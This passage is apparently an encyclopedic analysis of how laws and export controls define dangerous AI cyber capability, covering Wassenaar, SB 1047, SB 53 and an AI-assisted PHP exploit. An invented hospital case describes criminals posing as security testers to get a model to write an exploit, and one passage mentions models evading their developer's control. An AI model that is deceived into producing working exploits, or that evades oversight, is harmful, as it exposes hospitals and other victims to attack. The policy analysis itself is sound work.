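# Defining dangerous AI cyber capability by harm and uplift

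## Defining a dangerous cyber capability by function, by harm or by uplift

In AI law and policy, a dangerous cyber capability is an AI model's ability to attack computer systems, when that ability is strong enough to trigger special duties for the model's developer. The developer may then have to add safeguards, notify a regulator, hold back a release or stop training. Legislators, regulators and developers have tried to define this threshold in three main ways. A function-based definition specifies what a tool or model does, such as defeating a computer's protections, regardless of the consequences. A harm-based definition specifies a consequence that the drafters want to prevent, such as deaths or a set amount of damage. An uplift-based definition is based on uplift, which is how much more someone can do, or how much more cheaply, with the model than without it.

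All three kinds of definition are hard to draft because attackers and defenders rely on the same skills, which security specialists call dual use. The overlap is larger than outsiders tend to expect.

### One flaw, from discovery to patch

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or a system that lets someone do what its owner did not intend. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability. A vulnerability is called a zero-day until the people who could fix it learn about it, and an exploit for it is also called a zero-day.

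An attacker who has found a vulnerability cannot always do much with it, because modern systems have protections that limit its use. For example, data execution prevention stops a processor from running anything stored in memory meant for data, and address space layout randomization moves the parts of a program to unpredictable places in memory so that an attacker cannot tell where they are. A sandbox confines a program, so an attacker who takes it over gains little. A well-protected system, such as a fully updated browser or a well-defended network, is called a hardened target, and breaking into one often takes several vulnerabilities used in a chain.

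PHP is the programming language behind about 70% of the world's websites. In early August 2026, according to *PHP2Shell* (Pearlman, 2026), researchers at the security firm Calif, working with OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, found a way to take over machines that run it. Whether this was a zero-day depends on how strictly the term is defined, because *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that a small team of maintainers already knew of the bug.

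The accepted way to show that an attacker could use a software flaw is to build a working exploit. Bratus (2015), a computer scientist at Dartmouth College, explained why defenders need one as much as attackers do. Software vendors give low priority to flaws that existing protections already block, so they most value findings that work despite those protections. A typical demonstration makes the vulnerable program open the Windows calculator, which does no damage but proves that an outsider can make the program run something its makers never intended. *PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026) describes how AI helped researchers build a working attack on PHP and then helped defenders test the repair. Pearlman puts the repair at about 200 changed files and more than 10,000 lines of new code.

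Some information about the flaws had leaked before the PHP team released its patch on October 21. Reference numbers for them appeared on forums the day before, and Calif mistakenly published a video of its own exploit working. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attack attempts to October 17 and the start of mass activity to shortly after the patch came out. That order of events is common because anyone, including attackers, can compare the old code with the new and see what was wrong.

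Calif did what a criminal group would have done, up to and including the working exploit. Only the last step differed, because Calif's work went into a repair, while an attacker runs the exploit on a machine without the owner's consent. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's description that frontier AI found the flaws before attackers did. That description is about timing, and the model's share of the work would have looked much the same if a criminal had used it.

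### The export-control model: what the software does

The best-known function-based definition predates today's AI models and comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states founded in 1996. Its members keep common lists of weapons and sensitive civilian goods and license their export. The group has 42 participating states, according to the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2026), and an EU regulation makes the group's standards directly applicable law in every EU country.

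In 2013 the members added entries built around the term "intrusion software". Software must meet two conditions to fit the definition. First, it must be specially designed or modified either to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus products and firewalls, or to defeat "protective countermeasures", such as the memory protections and sandboxes described above. Second, it must either extract or alter data, or change a program's normal path of execution so that the program runs instructions from outside. Debuggers, reverse-engineering tools and copy-protection software are exempt. The definition does not refer to damage, victims or intent.

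The members controlled systems and software specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, along with the "technology" (in export law, the technical know-how) for developing intrusion software. They left intrusion software itself off the list because otherwise anyone who crossed a border with an infected laptop might have broken export law. The drafters had commercial spyware in mind. Just Security gives the example of FinFisher, which its makers marketed to secret police agencies as a way to install spyware covertly on a target's machine.

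The trouble began with the US draft of May 2015, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), which would have required a license to export these items anywhere except Canada. The bureau, which writes the Commerce Department's export rules, stated in the preamble that the entries included penetration testing products, which companies use to probe networks for weaknesses. It also counted unpublished research on vulnerabilities and their exploitation as controlled technology. Under the draft, it would have denied licenses by default for anything with zero-day exploit capabilities. EFF, a US digital rights group, thought the text went much further than the British version and could cover even the reporting of vulnerabilities.

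Security researchers objected to the draft. Martin and Willis (2015), writing for Google, expected the company to need thousands of licenses, perhaps tens of thousands, because the controls could cover emails, bug-tracking systems and some conversations in person. Their simplest demand was that nobody should need a license to report a bug to the people who can fix it. Bratus pointed out that analysts study captured malware by running it in a sandbox, and a malware sandbox is software specially designed to communicate with intrusion software. The draft also covered training exercises in which students break into deliberately weak programs, because the students' answers are intrusion software. He also quoted the bureau's guidance, under which technology for malware designed to damage or destroy systems would have fallen outside the control, because such malware need not perform either of the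 listed functions.

Access Now, another digital rights group, found the 2013 text less broad. It compared the text with the documentation of existing products and judged it narrowly tailored to tools used only for surveillance. Officials who had worked on the controls told Privacy International that they had never meant to cover legitimate research tools. Both points may be right without answering Bratus, because a definition can describe its intended targets accurately and still cover many other things. The phrase about communicating with intrusion software, which caused much of the problem, came from Wassenaar rather than the US government.

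The US government received almost 300 comments, dropped the draft and went back to its partners to renegotiate. They published new text in December 2017, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021) brought it into US law. The words "command and control" replaced the looser language about operating and communicating with intrusion software. A note exempted technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure", which means reporting a vulnerability to those responsible for fixing it, or analyzing it with them, to resolve it. It also exempted technology exchanged for "cyber incident response", which means exchanging necessary information about an incident with those responsible for dealing with it. The US rule added a license exception for most destinations. The exception does not apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the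 item on a system without the owner's authorization. Officials expected about 170 new license applications a year.

The repair added criteria other than function. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) explains that the exemptions depend on the end use and the end user. In its training example, a company may share controlled material abroad to teach a client's staff to find and fix weaknesses, but a course on exploiting a particular vulnerability in aid of offensive operations gets no exemption, even if much of the content is the same. An exporter can usually find out who the client is and what the course is for. The developer of an AI model with a very large public user base knows far less about each user, which is one reason the drafters of AI rules have mostly used other criteria.

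### Harm, uplift and the parts of a definition

A harm-based definition specifies the outcome to be prevented. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, referred to mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Because such a definition does not depend on technique, it still applies when the method of attack is new, and it does not cover a malware sandbox. An uplift-based definition compares what an actor can do with the model and without it. Developers are then not held responsible for attacks that were already easy, but the definition must state a baseline, meaning the tools and knowledge that the actor is assumed to have already.

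The three definitions apply differently to the PHP case. A function-based definition that covered building exploits against protected systems would have applied to GPT-5.6 Sol from August, even though the people using it were on the defenders' side. A harm-based definition would depend on the damage, which was still unclear on October 22. Popular AI noted that the widespread shutdowns were precautions by website operators and did not show that anyone had hacked the sites. On uplift, Pearlman thinks AI turned a flaw that was "too hard to exploit" into a working attack. If he is right, the uplift was large, but measuring it would require a comparison with equally skilled researchers working without the model.

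Most real definitions mix these styles and are easier to compare part by part. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example that an AI system must not raise by more than Y percentage points the likelihood that cybercriminals cause X amount of economic damage. The table compares this definition with the Wassenaar entries.

| Part | What the drafter has to decide | Koessler and colleagues' specimen | Wassenaar entries |
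|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Whose conduct counts: the model's own, a novice's, a criminal group's, a state's | Cybercriminals | Any exporter |
| Causal link | How closely the model must be tied to the result | Criminals use the system to cause the damage | None |
| Target | Which systems count | Any | Any computer or network-capable device |
| Consequence | What kind of harm counts | Economic damage | None |
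| Severity floor | The least harm that counts | X | None |
| Baseline | What the actor could do without the model | The likelihood without the system | None |

Small choices in these parts can change a definition a great deal. For the severity floor, a drafter has to decide whether to add up losses from separate attacks. Ten thousand ransomware victims who lose $50,000 each lose $500 million in total, though no single attack comes near that sum. For the causal link, the drafter has to decide how much a model must contribute, because a model that wrote the exploit and a model that only polished the ransom note both contributed something. The baseline may be the hardest part to define. If it includes every model already on the market, and five releases in a row each halve the cost of an attack, each release counts only as halving the cost, even though together they cut it to about 3% of what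 it was.

### Risk, capability and the need for an early trigger

A capability is something a model can do, while a risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. A model that can break into hospital networks poses little risk on an isolated server with a few trusted users and far more once anyone can download it, although its capability is the same. Koessler and colleagues name other factors that affect the risk, including the number, skill and willingness of malicious actors and how well society has prepared.

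Some industries set limits on risk directly. US aviation guidance holds that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Engineers can estimate such rates from component tests and long operating records, but nobody has a comparable record for AI-assisted cyberattacks. If p₀ is the yearly probability of a disastrous attack without the model and p₁ is the probability with it, the specimen threshold requires that p₁ − p₀ be no greater than Y. Suppose p₀ is 1% and p₁ is 2%. The model has doubled the probability of an attack, but the average wait for one is still fifty years, so a developer cannot learn from experience, in any useful time, that it has crossed such a threshold.

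The trigger, the finding that brings a duty into force, has to be observable before the harm occurs. Damage can support a lawsuit, but it comes too late to be the reason a developer must add safeguards before release. A tester can observe a capability in advance by giving the model a protected system and seeing whether it gets in. Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, is observable even earlier, and the EU's AI Act uses a figure of 10²⁵ operations to pick out models for closer attention. But compute is a poor guide to what a model can do with a vulnerability, and Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter.

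They propose setting capability thresholds based on acceptable risk, then using those thresholds for everyday decisions. A capability threshold is a stated level of model ability that brings duties into force. To set one, a company or regulator first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then builds a risk model, a map of the paths from a capability to a harm, and looks for the level of capability at which the risk would pass the limit. They would not rely on this calculation alone, because risk estimates are unreliable and a company with a fixed limit has a reason to produce low ones. They also found that developers in 2024 mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and seldom how likely that was, which can make thresholds stricter than the risk warrants.

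Developers still use capability thresholds. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes them as the most common approach in company safety frameworks, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as companies that use them to trigger stronger security and deployment controls. The 2025 paper also sensibly recommends that any risk threshold should lead evaluators with the same resources to the same verdict on the same model. A damage figure alone does not meet this standard, because two careful teams can start from the same $500 million floor, disagree about how many criminals would use the model and how fast defenders would patch, and so test for different capabilities.

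## California's SB 1047: damage from attacks on critical infrastructure

In October 2023 President Biden signed executive order 14110, which required AI developers to report to the federal government on what it called dual-use foundation models. The order defines these as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts (Federal Register, 2023). They must also perform very well, or be easily modified to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. One of the order's three examples is "enabling powerful offensive cyber operations through automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation" against many different systems.

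This wording is mostly function-based. It sets no minimum severity and no baseline. The neighboring example on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons does include an uplift test, since it covers models that substantially lower the barrier to entry for non-experts. The word "offensive" is almost all that distinguishes the cyber example from what Calif's researchers did with PHP. A model still meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards against misuse.

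The breadth mattered less because the order mainly required companies to report. They had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for a model's flaws and dangerous abilities, including any tests of finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. Until the Commerce Department set technical conditions, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so nobody had to decide which models were dangerous enough to be covered. The order lasted about fifteen months. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* dates the order's revocation to January 20, 2025, President Trump's first day back in office.

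### From "hazardous capability" to "critical harm"

California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, used the same compute figure but attached much heavier duties to it, so its definition of danger mattered more. Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) analyzes the March version of the bill, which relied on the term "hazardous capability". A model had one if someone could use it to enable any of several listed harms in a way that would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access" to such a model. The cyber harm on the list was at least $500 million of damage through attacks on critical infrastructure. This harm-based definition thus included an uplift test, whose baseline was an attacker with no model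 of that size. A capability counted even if outside experts had to modify the model to bring it out.

Before training a model, a developer had to determine whether it could reasonably rule out that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to one. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22, since nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. The committee replied that a developer who could not rule out the danger could still train the model with safeguards in place, and it expected most developers to be in that position.

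The Future of Life Institute, which supported the bill, called the $500 million floor remarkably high and very hard to assess in preliminary testing. It wanted developers to address any ability to facilitate attacks on critical infrastructure, whatever the damage. The institute was right about the testing problem, because a tester can watch a model break into a simulated water plant but cannot derive a dollar figure for the damage from the result. But removing the floor, which legislators kept, would have brought the clause close to a function-based definition and made it apply to a model that helps a water company's own staff probe their network.

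In June the Assembly removed the uplift test. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) explains that, under the test, the developer of an autonomous robot that went on a stabbing spree might escape the bill, because stabbing people is no harder without a robot. Wiener and the sponsors told the committee that they had only meant to exclude information that people could easily find elsewhere, such as online. The committee therefore replaced the test with an exclusion for publicly accessible information. It called this solution imperfect, partly because information found online might have come from another advanced AI.

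The robot example is a good argument against the old wording for physical violence but a weaker one for hacking. A security specialist would want to know roughly whether an attack would have been much harder without the model. The new exclusion covers only information, so it does not account for the time or skill that a model saves.

Lawmakers changed the bill again in August, according to the digests reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024). The earlier version banned releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it "can cause or enable" a critical harm. The new version banned release only if the risk was that the model "will cause or materially enable" one. Lawmakers also dropped a proposed state office, the Frontier Model Division, and the requirement to certify compliance under penalty of perjury. The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 on August 28, according to FastDemocracy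 (2024), and the Senate agreed the next day. The table compares three versions.

| Part | March 2024 | June 2024 | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central term | Hazardous capability | Critical harm | Critical harm |
| Causal link | Someone can use the model to enable the harm | "Caused or enabled" by the model | "Caused or materially enabled" by the model |
| Severity floor for cyberattacks | $500 million | Mass casualties or $500 million, in one incident or several related ones | Mass casualties or $500 million, from one attack or a series |
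| Model's part in the attack | Any | Any | Conducting it or giving precise instructions |
| Baseline | The harm would be much more difficult without such a model | Publicly accessible information does not count | Information an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere does not count |
| Developer's standard | Reasonably exclude the possibility | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care |

### The final cyber clause

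The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computing. In June 2024 the Assembly committee thought the operations threshold was roughly ten times the computing power used to train any existing model. The bill also covered copies of such models, including those that someone else had modified up to a set limit.

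A cyberattack counted as a critical harm only if it caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, a figure that would have risen with inflation from 2026. The bill does not define "mass casualties" or "damage", so a court would have had to decide how many deaths or injuries were enough, and whether damage included lost revenue and ransom payments or only the cost of repairs.

The attack also had to be on critical infrastructure, meaning assets, systems and networks whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, public health or safety in California. The definition lists no industries, so whether a system qualifies depends on the consequences of losing it. An attack that cost thousands of restaurants a combined billion dollars would probably not have counted under the cyber clause.

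It could still have come under one of two neighboring clauses. One covered damage on the same scale caused by a model acting with limited human oversight, if the act would have been a serious enough crime had a person committed it. The other covered "other grave harms" of comparable severity, which the bill did not specify.

For the harm to count, the model had to conduct the attack or provide "precise instructions" for conducting it. Lawmakers added that phrase after June and did not define it, but a general explanation of how ransomware works would not have been enough. The clause also covered a "series of cyberattacks", so losses from separate attacks could be added up if they formed a series. It is unclear whether attacks by criminals who have never met would form a series if they all used the same model. The June text had at least required the incidents to be related.

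Three exclusions narrowed the definition further:

- Harm from information did not count if an ordinary person could reasonably have got the information from sources other than a covered model.
- Harm from a covered model combined with other software did not count if the model made no material contribution to that software's ability to cause the harm.
- Harm did not count if the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model neither caused nor materially enabled it.

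*SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a guide to the amended bill, interprets the exclusion for public information as limiting the bill to marginal risks, or uplift. It says judges would probably apply the exclusion based on the developer's conduct by considering whether the attacker could have caused the harm anyway. On this reading, part of the uplift test that the Assembly removed in June returned in August.

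The phrase "other than a covered model" also addressed part of the committee's concern about AI-written information online. It excluded large models from the baseline, so a developer could not defend a new model by pointing out that a rival's large model already gave the same instructions. The baseline still included smaller models, and perhaps web pages where people had posted a large model's answers.

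### Turning a harm into a forecast

Most of the bill's duties fell before any attack, when there was no damage to count.

Before training began, the developer had to write and publish a safety and security protocol, with redactions where necessary. The protocol had to include a procedure for testing, with reasonable care, whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm. It also had to explain how the tests accounted for later modifications, which under the bill included removing the model's safeguards. The developer needed a way to shut the model down and had to describe when it would do so.

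Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model was "reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm", keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to add appropriate safeguards. Release was illegal if an unreasonable risk remained that the model would cause or materially enable such a harm. A developer could therefore find its model capable of a critical harm and still release it lawfully if the safeguards had reduced the risk enough. Under executive order 14110, by contrast, safeguards did not affect whether a model met the definition.

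The bill gives no probability at which a risk becomes unreasonable. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* describes an unreasonable risk as one that a reasonable person would not find reasonable, a common legal formulation that gives engineers little guidance. The bill lists what a court should consider in judging a developer's care: the quality of its protocol, whether it followed the protocol, how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously it investigated the risks. Because of the comparison with other developers, a developer would have had good reason to copy the strictest competing protocol.

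The state's attorney general could ask a court for an order against a developer before anyone was hurt. Developers faced fines for breaking the safety rules only if the violation caused harm, such as injury, property damage or theft, or an imminent threat to public safety. The fines could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model just over the $100 million threshold, that is about $10 million and then $30 million, far less than the $500 million in damage that defined the harm. The attorney general could also seek damages.

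### An invented case: ransomware in a hospital network

Suppose a criminal group wants to extort a chain of forty hospitals in California. Two weeks earlier, the vendor of the chain's remote-access software announced and patched a flaw, but the hospitals have not installed the patch. Nobody has published an exploit. A member of the group poses as a security tester and gets a covered model to write one. The group uses the exploit to enter the network, spreads through it without the model's help and runs ransomware bought from another gang. The hospitals turn ambulances away for nine days, and six patients die who would probably have lived.

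The easiest part to establish is that the target is critical infrastructure. Losing forty hospitals would have a debilitating effect on public health in the state, so the network qualifies, though a single small clinic might not.

Whether the damage reaches the $500 million floor is harder to decide, because it may depend on whether lost revenue counts. Suppose the chain spends $90 million on rebuilding its systems, pays a $20 million ransom, loses $330 million in revenue and settles with patients for $110 million. The total is $550 million with the lost revenue and $220 million without it. At the lower figure, the case depends on whether six deaths are mass casualties. If the group used the same exploit on a second hospital chain, the two chains' losses could be added together as damage from a series of attacks.

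The model did not conduct this attack, so the state would have to show that it gave precise instructions for doing so. The attorney general could argue that an exploit is literally a set of instructions, exact enough for a computer to follow. The developer could reply that the exploit only provided initial access, and that instructions for conducting the attack would also have to cover the rest of the break-in. The bill's wording supports either reading. If the model had worked as an agent and moved through the hospital network itself, it would have been conducting the attack, and this dispute would not arise.

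Material enablement depends on what the group would have done without the exploit. The model made the attack possible if the group had been trying for months to get in, but saved it only an afternoon if it already had an employee's stolen password. The exclusion for public information probably does not apply, because an ordinary person could read the vendor's announcement but could not have found a working exploit anywhere. It probably would apply if a researcher had posted an exploit online and the model had repeated it.

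The ransomware came from elsewhere, so the exclusion for other software has to be considered. The exploit appears to have made a material contribution, because it delivered the ransomware to machines the ransomware could not otherwise have reached. A model that had only translated the ransom note would fall under the exclusion. The developer's role is simple to establish, because it released the model to the public and the group used that release.

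Even if the attack meets every part of the definition of critical harm, the developer has broken the law only if it failed in one of its duties, such as taking reasonable care. A court would consider what the developer knew before release. Suppose its testers had found that the model could write working exploits for a third of newly patched flaws. To work out the risk of critical harm from that result, they would have needed to estimate how many groups would use the model and how much damage would follow.

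Suppose they counted 200 capable groups, gave each a 2% chance per year of attacking major infrastructure because of the model, and gave each attack a 1% chance of passing the floor. Then

200 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.04

critical harms a year, or one every 25 years on average. Another team that put both chances at 5% would get 0.5 a year, or one every two years, from the same test result. The bill does not say whether even the lower figure is acceptable.

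### Vagueness, liability and Anthropic's amendments

Critics repeatedly complained that the bill was vague. In April, CalChamber (2024), the California Chamber of Commerce's publication, called the requirements confusing and infeasible. The Senate Judiciary Committee partly agreed, finding some of the language arguably too vague and noting that the bill often relied on reasonableness. Eight members of Congress raised the matter again in August. In an August 19 letter to the Assembly's speaker, the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged that amendments had made the bill clearer and more flexible but still saw "substantial problems with the underlying construct". Fortune (2024) reported that Wiener called SB 1047 a "reasonable, light-touch bill".

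Supporters mainly answered that reasonable care is a very common legal standard and that developers already owe it under ordinary tort law, the law of civil wrongs. This is true, and SB 1047 set out more of what reasonable care would involve than existing law did. But courts usually decide what counts as reasonable care by looking at established practice and earlier cases, which is how a hospital knows roughly what a court expects of a surgeon. In 2024 there was little established practice for deciding how good at writing exploits a model could be before releasing it became careless.

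The Chamber of Commerce argued that liability should rest with the user who meant to do harm, because a developer cannot foresee or block every misuse. The best reply came from Anthropic (2024), the developer of the Claude models. It wrote to the Assembly in July that courts rightly would not blame a laptop's manufacturer for a terrorist attack planned on the laptop, since the manufacturer has no realistic way to prevent it. But a developer can in principle train an AI model to refuse, and Anthropic concluded that developers have a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable steps against it. This argument is weaker for hacking than for weapons of mass destruction, because many people who ask for an exploit are defenders, and a model that always refuses would not help them.

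Anthropic did not support the bill as it stood in July. It wanted the state to require each company to publish a protocol but let the company decide the contents. Under its proposal, the state could act before any harm only if a company failed to publish or follow its protocol, lied about it or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. If a catastrophe happened, a company would share liability if its protocol had fallen short of good practice in a way that contributed to the event. Anthropic also asked lawmakers to abolish the Frontier Model Division, remove what it called a "vague catch-all critical harm provision" and exclude US military and intelligence operations from the definition of critical harm.

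Anthropic's plan would have used the harm-based definition for what it is best suited to, judging an event that had already happened. A court would have considered actual financial losses and deaths, and nobody would have needed to agree beforehand on how likely the attack was. The drawback is that the state could have done little about a careless developer until an attack had caused hundreds of millions of dollars in damage or killed many people. Anthropic was counting on fear of liability to make companies careful, which works only if they think an attack is likely enough and expect the courts to trace it to them.

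By Anthropic's estimate, lawmakers went about halfway toward the changes it had requested. They dropped the proposed Frontier Model Division, narrowed the fines and made the quality of a company's protocol a factor in whether it had taken reasonable care. They kept the catch-all harm and did not add the military exclusion. On August 21, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It still worried that the attorney general could seek court orders before any harm occurred, and that auditors would have to judge a standard as open-ended as reasonable care.

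### The governor's veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) does not mention the cyber clause, the $500 million floor or the exclusions. His main objection was that the bill selected models by their cost and computing power. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous or more so, and that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". The Chamber of Commerce had made much the same point that spring. The objection has some force for cyberattacks, because the hospital group could have done the same damage with a model that cost $90 million to train, and SB 1047 would have placed no duties on that model's developer.

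He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a system was deployed in high-risk settings, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. This criticism makes sense for a model that screens patients or approves loans, but it applies poorly to hacking, because the damage occurs in the system the attacker targets, wherever the model is deployed. The model in the invented case might have run in an ordinary chat service with no connection to any hospital.

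Newsom agreed with Senator Scott Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing, and thought SB 1047 lacked that basis. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, quoted in a press release from Wiener's office, called the veto "an unnecessary and dangerous gamble" with public safety because catastrophic threats might appear quickly. A year later, California passed a narrower law, SB 53.

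## State laws and federal texts after SB 1047

On September 29, 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed Senator Wiener's narrower replacement, SB 53. The new law requires developers to publish how they assess and manage "catastrophic risk" and to report certain incidents to the state, but it does not ban the release of dangerous models. Like SB 1047, it applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but most of its requirements apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The definition of catastrophic risk determines what those developers have to assess and disclose.

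### The definition of catastrophic risk

The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to disaster on a set scale. More than 50 people must die or suffer serious injury, or more than $1 billion of property must be damaged or lost. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

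- It gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and the act is either a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

This is a harm-based definition with a list of acts attached. It is clearer than SB 1047 about casualties because it gives a number and counts serious injuries. The minimum damage is twice that in SB 1047. The target no longer has to be critical infrastructure, so a large enough attack on restaurants or retailers could count. The statute does not define "cyberattack".

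The single-incident rule limits which losses count together. Suppose ransomware costs 25,000 firms $50,000 each, or $1.25 billion in total. If a worm spread to all of them from one release, that would probably be a single incident. If an AI agent chose the firms one at a time over three months, it might have caused 25,000 incidents, each far below the damage floor. SB 1047 would have let the state add up losses from a series of attacks.

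The law also has four exclusions. One covers risk from information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model". SB 1047's baseline still included smaller models. The law closes that gap because the term "foundation model" covers general-purpose models of any size. Another exclusion covers lawful activity of the federal government, and is broader than the military and intelligence exclusion that Anthropic requested in 2024. A third closely follows SB 1047 and covers harm that a model causes together with other software, if the model did not contribute materially.

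Under the fourth exclusion, a fall in the value of a company's equity does not count as damage. If a breach costs a company $400 million in repairs and its shares lose $3 billion in value, the loss under SB 53 is $400 million. The statute leaves open whether lost revenue counts, a problem SB 1047 also had.

### Attacks that people direct

The words about human oversight apply to cyberattacks as well as to the other crimes in the clause. It is hard to read the clause any other way, because the cyberattack has to be a kind of "conduct with no meaningful human oversight". *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a guide by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine to a later statute with the same wording, likewise paraphrases the clause as covering "an unsupervised cyberattack".

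The cyber clause therefore does not cover an attack that people direct with a model's help, no matter how much the model helps or how many people die. In the invented hospital case, a criminal group used an exploit written by a model, but its members moved through the network themselves. Because people ran the attack, the dispute over "precise instructions" would not arise under SB 53. The clause on evading control would not apply either, since the group deceived the model and the model did not evade anyone's control.

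Weapons are treated differently. If the same group had asked the model how to make a nerve agent, expert-level assistance would have been enough, despite the group's close supervision.

A legislative finding at the start of the act lists "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" among the possible catastrophic risks from malicious uses and malfunctions. The finding could be used to argue for a broader reading, but that argument would probably fail. The finding is also consistent with the narrow clause, because a criminal who sends out an agent and leaves it to work alone is still using AI maliciously.

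It is harder to say how much supervision is "meaningful." Someone who types one instruction and comes back a week later has not supervised the attack in any ordinary sense. Approving each step without reading it is intervention, though perhaps not meaningful intervention. If a criminal reads the agent's reports every few hours and chooses the next target, the attack is probably outside the definition. The wording has the odd result that more careful supervision by the attacker can take an attack out of the law. More attacks will fall within the clause as agents need less guidance, but skilled groups that use a model as one tool among several will stay outside it.

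### How lawmakers removed "dangerous capability"

SB 53 covered assistance until late in the session. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on July 16, 2025, describes a version that defined "dangerous capability" separately. A model had a dangerous capability if it could do any of four things, including "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". The requirement of limited human intervention applied to a different item, which covered extortion, theft and serious or violent felonies. That version defined catastrophic risk as a risk of large-scale harm from an incident involving a dangerous capability.

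That draft combined a list of what a model could do with a minimum level of harm that excluded ordinary hacking. By September, lawmakers had made the list part of the definition of catastrophic risk. They moved cyberattacks into the item on unsupervised crimes, dropped the words "or assist in", and replaced "limited human intervention" with no meaningful oversight, intervention or supervision. They also halved the minimum number of casualties, which broadened the definition in that respect.

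| Part | SB 1047, final text | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53, enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casualty floor | "Mass casualties", undefined | More than 100 people dead or seriously injured | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured |
| Damage floor | $500 million | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| Adding up attacks | One attack or a series | One incident, scheme or course of conduct | One incident |
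| Target | Critical infrastructure | Any | Any |
| Model's part in a cyberattack | Conducting it or giving precise instructions | Conducting it or assisting in it | Conducting it without meaningful human oversight |
| Baseline | Information an ordinary person could reasonably get, other than from a covered model | None stated | Publicly accessible information, other than from a foundation model |

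The same committee's second *SB 53* analysis (2025), written for a hearing on September 11, lists the merger among several changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". Other changes raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and dropped independent audits. The committee did not explain why assistance with cyberattacks was removed while assistance with weapons stayed. In a letter that the analysis quotes, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups raised other objections, such as the focus on large companies, the risk to trade secrets and the size of the fines.

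The committee gave a general reason for the list of acts. After his veto, Newsom had commissioned experts to advise on frontier models, and they recommended that lawmakers concentrate on marginal risk, meaning risk beyond what society already accepts from older technologies such as search engines. This is the same idea as uplift, with the search engine as the baseline. The committee reasoned that each act on the list used to require expert knowledge. It wrote that launching a large cyberattack once took a skilled computer scientist, whereas a frontier model can write virus code and can also find exploitable flaws by itself.

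Only the second half of that example fits the clause. A model that writes a virus for a person to use is assisting in a cyberattack, and lawmakers had just removed assistance. If marginal risk is the test, a model's help to an unskilled criminal ought to count, because a search engine could not have provided it.

There are still reasonable arguments for the change. "Assist" is a broad word, and a model that corrected the grammar of a phishing email would arguably have assisted in any attack that followed. Police can also arrest a person who directs an attack, but there may be no one to arrest when an agent acts alone. However, both points apply to chemical weapons too, and there lawmakers solved the problem by requiring the assistance to be expert-level. They could have required the same for hacking, or used the phrase "precise instructions" from SB 1047.

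### What a developer may leave out

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk but lets each large developer decide how good at hacking a model has to be before the developer must act. The developer has to publish a "frontier AI framework" describing, among other things, the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it applies safeguards based on the results.

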